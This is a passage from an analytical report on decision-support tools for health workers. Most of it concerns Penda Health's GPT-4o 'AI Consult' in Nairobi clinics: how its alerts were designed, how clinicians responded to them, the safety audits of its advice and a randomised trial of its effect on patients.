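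The CHWs had far more training than those in Lesotho. They had completed a 24-month basic course and five six-hour sessions on high blood pressure, and had passed written and practical tests. The app also displayed the reason for each recommendation so that they could check it. Yet the app made 11 wrong medication recommendations in 217 visits, and the CHWs never disagreed with its treatment advice. The reviewing doctor disagreed with its blood pressure advice at seven visits.

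Most of the errors were the same mistake about starting statins, and all came in the first three months, although the developers had tested the app with invented patients beforehand. No one went to hospital as a result of treatment. Median systolic pressure fell by 7.5 points, but nearly all the patients were already on medication and the study had no comparison group. The CHWs may have agreed with the app because its advice was nearly always right, but on this evidence only the doctor served as a check on the software. A programme that gives CHWs authority to treat should therefore have someone review their cases, at least for the first few months and after each update.

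### Authority to treat and accuracy of the score

Lesotho offers the clearest test of whether authority to treat matters more than an accurate score, because accuracy was the same in all the villages. CHWs diagnosed people with the same tablets and rules everywhere. In villages where CHWs could treat, more than twice as many previously untreated people started medication as in villages where they could only refer.

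More accurate screening could not have achieved this. The share of ill people who get treatment is the share screening detects multiplied by the share of those detected who start treatment. Suppose screening detects 80 of 100 people with untreated high blood pressure. If 37% of those 80 start treatment, as in Lesotho's referral villages, about 30 people get treated. A perfect test would raise that to 37, whereas allowing community workers to treat people would raise it to 70 even with the same imperfect test.

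For Guatemala's midwives, by contrast, better detection would help more than better transport. When about 91% of referred women reach a facility, detecting 80 of 100 complications gets 73 women there. Perfect transport would add 7, and perfect detection would add 18. The better investment therefore depends on whether more women are lost because their complications go undetected or because they don't reach a facility after referral. A blood pressure cuff was a good investment in Tecpán because nobody had been measuring blood pressure.

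The authority to treat can also lie with someone other than the CHW. In a South African trial by Siedner, Magula and colleagues (2025), patients measured their own blood pressure, CHWs collected the data and delivered the medicines, and a nurse elsewhere used an app to help make the decisions. AHRI, a South African research institute, reports that this significantly improved blood pressure control. Gerber and colleagues describe a similar result from Colombia and Malaysia, where doctors prescribed the drugs and other health workers delivered them. Systolic pressure fell by 11.5 points there, while in Lesotho it fell by 4.2 points more than in the comparison group. The trials differ too much in their patients and in their provision of free medicines to allow a fair ranking. But they suggest that what matters is that someone with authority decides promptly and the pills reach the patient's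 home. In India's programme, patients could not count on getting the pills even when they saw a doctor.

Accuracy matters more as the worker's authority grows. *Untreated, uncontrolled and below-target hypertension in southern Africa* cites a small check in Lesotho in which standard readings on a single day overestimated diagnoses of high blood pressure by 20% and underestimated them by nearly 8%, compared with 24-hour monitoring. Readings on a second day, which the trial required for most people, should reduce such errors. In a referral village, a nurse can recheck the blood pressure of someone wrongly diagnosed, but where the CHW treats, that person may take pills for years. This risk is tolerable for cheap, well-understood drugs whose effects a CHW can check every month or two, but much less so for an irreversible treatment.

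Guatemala's newborn programme now provides some treatment. Venzor Strader and colleagues report that technicians treat thrush and nappy rash at home, and show parents how to feed and watch a small baby, because families were refusing to go to a hospital that was often full. A woman who needs a caesarean still has to travel, even if her midwife is allowed to provide treatment.

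## AI Consult in Nairobi: designing alerts and getting clinicians to answer them

The CHWs in San Lucas Tolimán never disagreed with their app's treatment advice. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had nearly the opposite problem with a language model that could comment on any case. Many of its clinical officers did not ask for the comments, or read them and carried on as before.

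AI Consult checks the notes, tests, diagnosis and prescriptions that a clinical officer types into the electronic record. It does not sort patients or compute a risk score. Clinical officers can diagnose and prescribe, so they can act on its comments at once. Their original decision stands unless they change it.

Penda used fixed rules before AI Consult. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year after Penda introduced them, while other work to improve quality was also under way. But the rules covered only some common conditions, and a clinical officer may see a newborn, a pregnant woman and a man with chest pain in the same morning.

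### A button that confident clinicians did not press

Version 1 of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, ran only when the clinical officer clicked a button and chose a short summary, a longer consultation with some teaching, or a management plan. In September Penda added a fourth option, a critique of the notes. The short summary accounted for 61% of all uses.

Korom and colleagues say that clinicians used version 1 in about 60% of visits, but the system's logs suggest a lower average. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed 258,106 visits and found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, and was 21.7% overall. A safety audit, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reports 46.8% for July to September 2024, with seven of the 16 clinics above 60% by September.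 The 60% figure therefore seems to describe the clinics that used the system most, or perhaps a later month.

Some clinicians feared at first that the tool would replace them. Penda ran repeated training sessions, and interviewees said their trust grew. One clinician counted more than three sessions, led first by physicians and then by the IT team. Others complained that the network failed, that the model recommended drugs not sold in Kenya, or that it misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

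The main weakness of a tool that gives advice only on request is that a clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to use it, and more training could not fix this. Several clinicians used the tool only for complex or unclear cases. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that developers should look for alternatives to asking clinicians to seek advice.

Positive ratings of version 1 were poor evidence that clinicians acted on its advice. Clinicians rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. But when Penda's quality team reviewed 100 early cases, it found many in which clinicians had not acted on correct, usable advice.

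### Red, yellow and green

Version 2, from January 2025, runs without the clinician asking for it. Each time the clinician fills in a main field (complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | On the screen | What the clinician must do |
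|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing; opening it is optional |
| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it, then change the decision or leave it |

Korom and colleagues describe a clinician who diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old but left out the anaemia shown in the child's blood count. After a red alert flagged the count, the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. In another case, a clinician removed an antibiotic from the prescription of a toddler with ordinary diarrhoea.

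If a clinician acknowledges a red alert and does nothing else, their original decision stands, so the more likely failure with red alerts is ignoring good advice. Clinicians can still over-rely on the tool by accepting a wrong correction, or by not thinking a case through because the tick is green.

Penda set the boundary between yellow and red alerts in the prompt, with definitions and worked examples. The examples made missing vital signs a red alert, because a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered far too many red alerts. It was not unreasonable to ask for the missing history, but recording all of it would have drastically changed how Penda's clinicians take notes, so the team made the rule more lenient.

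Penda made further changes after the launch in response to clinicians' complaints. It rewrote the prompt so that alerts no longer called for tests its clinics could not do or details they did not routinely collect. Such alerts are useless even if a specialist would agree with them.

### When to interrupt

Penda first planned to call the model when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or the pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because the clinician had usually explained the next steps already and it was uncomfortable to take them back in front of the patient. Calling the model too early is no better, because the clinician then gets criticism of half-finished notes. After several attempts, the team settled on calling it when the clinician leaves a field.

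That choice could cause a loop of alerts. If a red alert about the vital signs appeared while a clinician was typing the clinical notes, they had to click outside the notes field to acknowledge it, and the software treated that click as the end of the notes. It sent the incomplete notes to the model, which returned another red alert, and acknowledging that one could start the cycle again. Engineers fixed this by no longer counting an acknowledgement as leaving the field.

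The first design had only red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell because many useful comments did not justify an interruption. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw no alert kept waiting in case one was coming.

Testing before the launch had missed that the system slowed down under many simultaneous calls. Penda's staff saw that responses were arriving too late only when they sat with clinicians at every clinic. The engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time to under three seconds. Penda had already passed over slower "reasoning" models because it considered a timely comment more useful than a slightly better one that arrived late.

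Even a fast alert came late for clinicians who wrote their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicines. Penda's coaches asked them to type their notes during the visit, which was a major change for some.

### Training alone, then training with follow-up

Penda gave version 2 to half its clinical officers at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025, choosing them at random within each clinic. For the other half, the software ran in silent mode. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse and report the results. Seven of the 18 authors work at OpenAI and ten work at Penda, so nearly all had an interest in a good result.

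The study covers 106 clinicians, 57 with the tool and 49 without. It reports 39,849 visits, though the visits listed for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each came from. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. A treatment error could be an unnecessary antibiotic, a seriously wrong dose or a missing referral.

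In February, the induction period, clinicians had initial training but no organised follow-up. From March, Penda added three forms of follow-up. Respected colleagues at each clinic ("peer champions") and branch managers explained the tool and coached clinicians individually. Teaching sessions went through real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved the patient's care. Each clinician also received their own figures for unresolved red alerts and their decile rank among their peers, and many were surprised by their rank.

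The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool than among those without it, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | February: initial training | March–April: coaching and feedback added |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
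| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

After training alone, the difference in treatment errors could easily have been due to chance. With follow-up, the difference was clear. It works out to errors in roughly 49% of visits instead of 57%, or one fewer error for every 14 visits.

Korom and colleagues credit the coaching and feedback with much of the improvement. These probably helped, but the study cannot show how much, because no group received the improved tool without the coaching. Penda was fixing the prompt and the slow responses during February, so clinicians in March had a better tool as well as more encouragement. About 13% of clinicians' ratings were negative in the first two weeks, compared with between 4% and 7% afterwards. Clinicians had also had a month to get used to the tool.

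The difference between the two periods is also uncertain. The published confidence intervals for treatment errors imply that a difference this large between February and the later weeks would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and errors in choosing tests did not improve. A fairer test would have given all the clinicians the finished tool and coached only half of them. The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, but it measured different outcomes, so it cannot show how much the coaching contributed.

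When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had answers for only about 39% of visits.

Consultations also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The difference was largest in visits where the software ran many checks. For a clinician with the study's typical caseload, that adds about two hours a week. Agweyu and colleagues later found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may have shrunk as clinicians got used to the tool.

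### Left in red

Penda tracked whether clinicians were responding mainly through the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category came back red. If a clinician changes something after a red alert, the software checks again, and a resolved problem normally turns yellow or green. The software also logged silent alerts for the comparison group, so Penda could see how many visits would have ended in red if nobody had seen an alert.

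| Share of visits | AI group, start | AI group, end | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check red in at least one category | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| Left in red | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% at the start, 40% later |

At the start, the two groups left about the same share of visits in red, so the pop-up that clinicians had to acknowledge was having almost no effect. Penda's staff read the red alerts and found them generally good before they began the coaching.

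Clinicians may have left alerts unresolved because they didn't see them, clicked them away unread, or read them and disagreed, and a high rate of unresolved alerts does not distinguish between these reasons. During the induction period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the software had produced several red alerts advising oxygen and a second look at the child's breathing. Nobody can tell whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not yet appearing reliably on screens and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements.

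A young adult in the comparison group, who had chest pain and a fast pulse, also died. The software had logged several red alerts for this patient, but it was running in silent mode, so nobody could have seen them. Silent mode gave the study a clean comparison, but anyone who uses it with real patients should decide beforehand whether somebody will monitor the most serious alerts.

By the end, the AI group left half as many visits in red as the comparison group, a 20-point gap. Roughly half of that gap came from changes after an alert, and the other half from visits that did not start red. This estimate allows for visits that start red but end up yellow or green even when nobody sees the alerts, because the clinician fills in more of the record.

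Korom and colleagues read the fall in first-check reds as learning, since clinicians were avoiding mistakes before any alert about them. The rate fell for treatment considered separately, and also for history, which comes first in the visit and so couldn't have been affected by earlier alerts in the same visit. It did not fall in the comparison group. This is good evidence that clinicians learned something, though they may have learned to write notes that don't trigger red alerts. By the end, their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the comparison group. Switching the tool off for a few weeks would show whether the habits last. Obong'o and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly studied what happens when such tools are withdrawn.

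### The clinicians who relapsed

Clinicians varied widely around the average. Among the most responsive tenth, the left-in-red rate fell from 20% or less to zero. Clinicians in the middle also improved a good deal. Among the least responsive tenth, the rate rose again towards the end of the coaching period.

Korom and colleagues suggest that this last group was generally disengaged. They may be right, but the group is only five or six people, and the study does not report what was in the alerts they left unresolved. Some may have been ignoring every alert, while others may have disagreed for good reasons or gone back to the habit of writing their notes after the patient had left. More of the same coaching is unlikely to help any of them much. A senior clinician who reviewed 20 unresolved alerts with each of them would soon find out which problem they had.

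Few other employers could do even what Penda did. Its quality team could see the inputs, colours and final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day, and managers and colleagues at each clinic could follow up. Obong'o and colleagues warn that Penda's clinics have much better infrastructure than most in Kenya. A public dispensary with a single clinical officer has no peer champion, and possibly nobody who would read the figures. OpenAI calls the distance between what models can do and how people use them the "model-implementation gap", and closing it in Nairobi took a lot of ordinary management.

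### What a colour was worth

The study compared the final colour in each category with the physicians' verdict on the same visit, for both groups together.

| Visits in which physicians found an error | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

For treatment, physicians found errors in about half of all visits. The chance of an error was about two in three when the final colour was red and one in three when it was green. For tests, clinicians whose final colour was red were no more likely to have made an error than those whose final colour was green, so a red alert about tests hardly justified interrupting the clinician.

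The figure for green is more worrying, because the physicians disagreed in a third of the visits whose treatment ended in green. Penda added the tick so that clinicians would stop waiting, and it works, but they can easily take it as approval. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Penda clinician named Njeri welcomed feedback such as "you're on the right track". A neutral sign such as "check complete" would have stopped the waiting without seeming to approve the treatment.

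These percentages are rough because the physicians often disagreed. When two of them judged the same treatment, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22, on the scale used for the Tamil Nadu audit). The physicians and the model also had only the notes, so a clinician who examined a child properly but wrote just two lines about it would look careless.

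Red alerts were also frequent. About 45 in 100 visits with AI Consult began with at least one red check, compared with the 23 in 100 interrupted by the lower threshold in the example of the nurse. The software returned an average of seven or eight responses of any colour per visit. All 36 clinicians who answered the survey said the tool improved their care, but 21 of the 57 did not answer. Some respondents asked for fewer prompts, and one complained that the advice kept changing during the visit.

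### Rewarding clinicians for clearing alerts

Penda praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well, and judged this largely by how few of their visits ended with a red alert. But a clinician can clear a red alert by correcting a mistake, adding a finding they had failed to write down, rewording the notes until the alert goes away, or giving up a decision that was right.

One clinician said that the tool showed red for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Keeping the injection counts against the clinician, while switching to tablets may clear the alert and improve their ranking, even though the patient would vomit up the medicine.

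Suppose the treatment alert turns red in 100 visits and 68 of them contain a real error, as in the table. A clinician with perfect judgement changes the treatment in those 68 and leaves 32 in red. A colleague who changes the treatment every time leaves none in red, so Penda's ranking puts the colleague first. The true numbers will differ, because the 68% comes only from visits that stayed red, but the ranking would favour clinicians who always give way as long as some alerts are wrong. Limongi's worry about systems that demand a written reason for each disagreement also applies here, because although overriding AI Consult took only one click, from March it also lowered a clinician's rank among their colleagues.

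Clinicians may have learned to do what a language model would grade well. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, grade the visits. The AI group had 21.5% and 19.1% fewer treatment errors by the models' grades, compared with 12.7% fewer by the physicians'. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it, since a language model also produced the alerts. But disagreement among the physicians could also explain the gap, because it would make a real effect look smaller.

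Compliance cannot be the full explanation, because physicians who knew nothing about the tool also preferred the AI group's work. They found inappropriate medicines in 52% of the AI group's visits and 59% of the other group's, a difference that clinicians could not easily produce by rewording their notes. Unjustified tests were slightly more common in the AI group (15.8% versus 13.9%). This may be due to chance, but it would also be expected if some clinicians ordered tests to make alerts go away.

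Penda could keep the ranking but change what it rewards. A senior clinician could review a small random sample of each person's red alerts, both cleared and overridden, and count a justified override as a good response and a needless change as a bad one. This would take more staff time than calculating a percentage from a database but, unlike a target of zero, it would give clinicians a reason to read the alert before deciding.

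## AI Consult in Nairobi: good advice, harmful advice and the effect on patients

Two panels of Kenyan physicians have counted how often Penda's clinicians followed harmful advice from AI Consult and how often they ignored good advice. The first panel reviewed version 1, which gave advice only on request, and the second reviewed version 2, which used traffic-light colours. A randomised trial of version 2 also followed patients for two weeks to see whether they did better.

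### Version 1 in 1,469 records

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers July to September 2024. Penda recruited 30 physicians, trained them for half a day and gave them a random sample of visits in which the clinician had asked for the longest form of advice. The physicians compared the clinician's first notes, GPT-4o's advice and the final record. Most records had one reader, and a second physician checked one in ten records.

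The physicians found a safety concern in the first notes for 547 of the 1,469 records (37%), most often an unsuitable medicine or a serious diagnosis that the clinician had not considered. They rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 137 of those records.

The reviewers judged that 99% of responses mostly or fully followed Kenyan guidelines and that 3.4% contained invented or inaccurate information. Some of these errors occurred because the model lacked local knowledge. It read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", and it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A clinician who works there would probably recognise both mistakes.

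But 115 responses (7.8%) included a recommendation that the physicians considered harmful, 37 of them seriously so. The table shows what happened to this advice and to the risks already in the clinicians' notes.

| | Fully | Partly | Not at all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician adopted harmful advice | 25 | 42 | 48 | 115 |
| Advice removed a risk in the first notes | 67 | 51 | about 420 | about 540 |

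According to the paper's abstract, the tool "fully mitigated" existing risk in 118 records, but the detailed results show full mitigation in 67 and partial mitigation in 51. Coincidentally, 67 harmful recommendations also reached the final record in whole or in part.

### Over-reliance and neglect in the same clinics

According to the audit, clinicians acted on 67 of 115 harmful responses (58%). They acted on beneficial advice in 118 of the roughly 540 records that already had a risk (22%). Because good advice was so much more common, the tool still reduced nearly two existing risks for every harmful recommendation that got into a record. A manager deciding whether to keep the tool needs these counts, while the rates are more useful for judging how well clinicians tell good advice from bad.

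Clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 917 of all 1,469 records (62%), but the physicians found no risk in 803 records, many of which needed no change. The 362 visits in which the advice was helpful but the clinician still went ahead with a risky plan are a better measure of neglect. If the 118 reductions in risk also came from helpful advice, clinicians used such advice in about a quarter of the visits where it could have reduced risk.

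Clinicians followed bad advice in 67 visits and did not follow good advice in 362. These findings are compatible, because the same clinician can accept a bad drug suggestion in one visit and skip a paragraph about a missed diagnosis in another.

The evidence of over-reliance is weaker than the 58% suggests, however. The researchers reviewed the 37 serious concerns again and found that most were omissions. In some, the model had endorsed a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who never read that response and changed nothing would still have a record that matched the harmful advice. If the advice had been good, the same inaction would count as ignoring it. Inaction alone therefore raises the 58% and lowers the 22%, and it probably explains some of the gap between them. One physician also contributed 10 of the 37 serious concerns.

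Some clinicians followed harmful suggestions, and in one visit this led to an inappropriate antibiotic. The most common harmful suggestion was an unsuitable medicine (54 of the 115). When clinicians changed a record because of the advice, they changed the treatment plan in 79% of cases and the history or examination in only 24%. Adding a medicine to a prescription is easier than examining the patient again, which may partly explain why clinicians were relatively likely to follow harmful advice, though the audit did not test this.

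Penda's quality team followed up on the harmful responses and found no patient hurt by them. The audit had no comparison group, and its sample was unusual. Obong'o and colleagues found that the longest form of advice made up 15% of requests in 2024, and that some clinicians used it only for complex cases or for learning. The short summaries that most clinicians preferred may have done better or worse than the audited responses.

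### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues tested version 2, still running on GPT-4o, at all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to use the same electronic record without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failure meant the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event, again without knowing the study group.

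The trial was more independent of the tool's makers than the earlier study by Korom and colleagues. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical guidance but took no part in the design or analysis. However, two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
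| Admitted to hospital or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not show a benefit. Before adjustment, the odds of failure were 8% higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.08, calculated from the raw counts).

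### How adjustment can reverse a result

A reversal like this can happen when the two groups are unevenly spread across clinics whose patients have different risks. In a hypothetical example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter at each of two clinics.

| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
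| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because most patients who got it were at the clinic with sicker patients. Adjusting for clinic means comparing patients within each clinic, which shows the benefit.

The Penda trial randomised clinical officers rather than patients, and some clinics ended up with many more patients in one group. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely to have a treatment failure whoever saw them, the raw comparison would make AI Consult look worse than it was. A few officers with many patients and many failures could have a similar effect. The paper has no failure counts by clinic, so imbalance between the groups is a plausible but unproven explanation. The team has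 promised to release anonymised data, including outcomes, within a year of publication.

The adjusted figure is preferable because randomising only 103 people can easily produce unbalanced groups. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent results, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them. With so few failures per clinic, most of the estimates would point in the same direction as the average. WNYC reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", but that figure describes the adjusted odds. The number of failures was slightly higher in the group with the tool.

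### The size of effect the trial could detect

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. The result was imprecise because the trial was sized for such a large effect. They partly blame the imprecision on fewer failures than they had anticipated, but the comparison group's rate was 2.0%, as planned.

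By the standard formula and the trial's own assumptions, detecting a one-quarter fall in treatment failures, from 2% to 1.5%, would require about 36,000 patients and about four times as many clinical officers as the trial had. The actual fall may be smaller. Korom and colleagues had found 12.7% fewer treatment errors with the tool once coaching was in place. If every treatment failure came from such an error, and failures fell in proportion, the failure rate would drop from 2% to about 1.75%. A trial would need roughly 150,000 patients to detect that. Bilal Mateen of the health non-profit PATH, the trial's senior author, told WNYC that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

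The trial therefore could not have confirmed a benefit of the size the earlier study implied, but it does make a halving of the failure rate unlikely. The plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

The evidence on safety is limited in the same way. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, and independent reviewers found no hospital admissions or deaths caused by it. But with 14 admissions or deaths in one group and 17 in the other, the confidence interval runs from 70% lower odds to nearly double the odds. They acknowledge that the trial could not detect rare serious harms. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral on arrival, for whom bad advice could do the most damage.

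### Better notes and much the same prescriptions

The panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 68% higher for completeness and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The panel did not know which clinicians had the tool, but it read their notes, and the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into those notes. Some of the improvement may therefore be the model's own text. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided depending on notes in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* by using on-site physicians and laboratory tests at two Nigerian clinics.

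Agweyu and colleagues also checked what clinicians did for a few common conditions, and here the groups hardly differed.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fever of 38°C or more: received antibiotics | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
| Fever of 38°C or more: antibiotics correctly given or withheld | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| Children under five assessed for malnutrition: referred to a nutritionist | 44 of 130 (34%) | 35 of 120 (29%) |
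| New diagnosis of high blood pressure: started treatment | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) |
| At risk of type 2 diabetes: tested | 74 of 1,447 (5%) | 92 of 1,578 (6%) |

Most of these groups are small, so the results could miss a moderate improvement. Still, the estimates for three of the four measures of correct care were worse with the tool, so a large overall improvement in treatment seems unlikely. The only clear gain was in antibiotic spending, which was $0.15 lower per patient after adjustment. Clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics rather than prescribing fewer. The model cost $0.04 per patient, not counting the work of building and running the system.

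### A thousand red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated each alert's advice, recorded how far the clinician had followed it, and decided whether the clinician's response was justified. The paper's flow diagram links these judgements, so readers can work out how clinicians responded to good and bad advice.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
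|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| All | 195 (19.5%) | 573 (57.3%) | 232 (23.2%) | 1,000 |

About 92% of the advice was safe or mostly safe, and about 4% was unsafe to some degree. Clinicians rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe recommendations (40%), compared with 206 of the 918 safe ones (22%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so clinicians had some ability to spot unsafe advice.

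Clinicians fully followed unsafe recommendations about as often as safe ones, at 9 of 42 (21%) and 180 of 918 (20%). They partly followed another 16 unsafe recommendations, but the diagram does not show whether they followed the dangerous part. They rejected the remaining 17 (40%). They also rejected 206 safe recommendations, about 12 for every unsafe one they rejected.

Clinicians at least partly followed harmful advice about as often in the trial (25 of 42, or 60%) as in the audit of version 1 (67 of 115, or 58%). They also at least partly followed 78% of the safe red alerts in the trial, whereas they had used only about a quarter of the helpful advice in version 1. The two reviews measured different things, since the trial's panel looked only at red alerts, which clinicians have to acknowledge, and asked whether clinicians had followed the advice, not whether a risk had gone away. Still,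 interrupting clinicians with an alert seems to lead them to follow more good advice without making them better at rejecting harmful advice.

The panel judged only 284 of the 1,000 responses justified, which looks damning. How it reached that figure makes it less so.

| Clinician's response to the alert | Justified, in the panel's view |
|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 of 195 (92%) |
| Followed partly | 86 of 573 (15%) |
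| Not followed | 18 of 232 (8%) |

In effect, the panel approved of clinicians who followed all of the alert's advice and of few others. Clinicians partly followed 298 recommendations that the panel had rated only "mostly" safe. That seems reasonable, yet the panel found at least 212 of those responses unjustified. Its verdicts on refusals are odder, since it judged only 18 justified and clinicians had refused unsafe advice 17 times. Either the 18 include all 17, which means the panel approved only one of the other 215 refusals, or the panel faulted clinicians for refusing advice it had called unsafe.

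The panel also had only the notes, so it could not see a good reason that an officer had left out, such as a family's inability to pay for a test. The 28.4% is therefore probably too harsh a measure of clinicians' judgement. Even on a generous reading, clinicians neglected some good advice. They rejected 130 recommendations that the panel considered definitely safe and appropriate. The panel accepted only 18 refusals of any kind, so it found no good reason for at least 112 of the 130.

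### Why patients did not measurably benefit

The simplest explanation is that most of Penda's patients get better anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with illnesses that clear up on their own, so even a good improvement in reasoning may change few outcomes. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure. With so few failures to prevent, the trial would probably have missed a modest benefit even if all the other explanations were wrong.

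The trial's 14-day follow-up could also miss harm that appears later. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told WNYC about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, she said, he would have gone home. His cold might well have cleared up within two weeks, and the follow-up would then have recorded a success. Harm from high blood pressure and diabetes takes far longer to appear.

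Penda's clinicians had plenty of room to make better decisions. The audit's physicians had found a safety concern in 37% of first notes, and the physicians in Korom and colleagues' study had found treatment errors in about half of visits. Treatment failures were rare, however, which suggests that many of the errors physicians find in notes do patients no harm within two weeks. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's good baseline care left little room for improvement, as its clinics already had audits, peer review and regular feedback, but this explanation fits the rare treatment failures better than the frequent errors.

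Clinicians ignored more than a fifth of the safe alerts and followed most of the rest only in part, which must have reduced the benefit to patients. Coaching of the kind Penda had tried earlier might have increased that benefit, but if it had simply taught clinicians to comply, they would also have followed more of the unsafe advice. A newer model could reduce the number of unsafe recommendations from 42 in 1,000, but it would not by itself lead clinicians to accept the 206 in 1,000 that were safe and that they rejected.

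The comparison group may have benefited from AI Consult too. The trial began four days after Korom and colleagues' study ended, in the same network, so many officers in the comparison group had probably used version 2 in the preceding weeks. If they kept the habits they seemed to have learned from the alerts, the two groups would have been more alike than intended. Officers in both groups also worked side by side and could swap advice, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison officers access to the tool.

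As with the doctors' appointments in Andhra Pradesh, a correct diagnosis does little for patients who go home without medication. Fewer than a quarter of patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment in either group, and only about one in 20 people at risk of diabetes had a test. Some may have wanted to wait or been unable to pay. The software checks the clinician's decision and does not address these obstacles.

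A less favourable possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. The near-identical handling of fever and blood pressure supports this, but the earlier study's finding of fewer inappropriate medicines counts against it. The trial cannot show whether this happened, because physicians graded the treatment plans from the record and nobody re-examined the patients.

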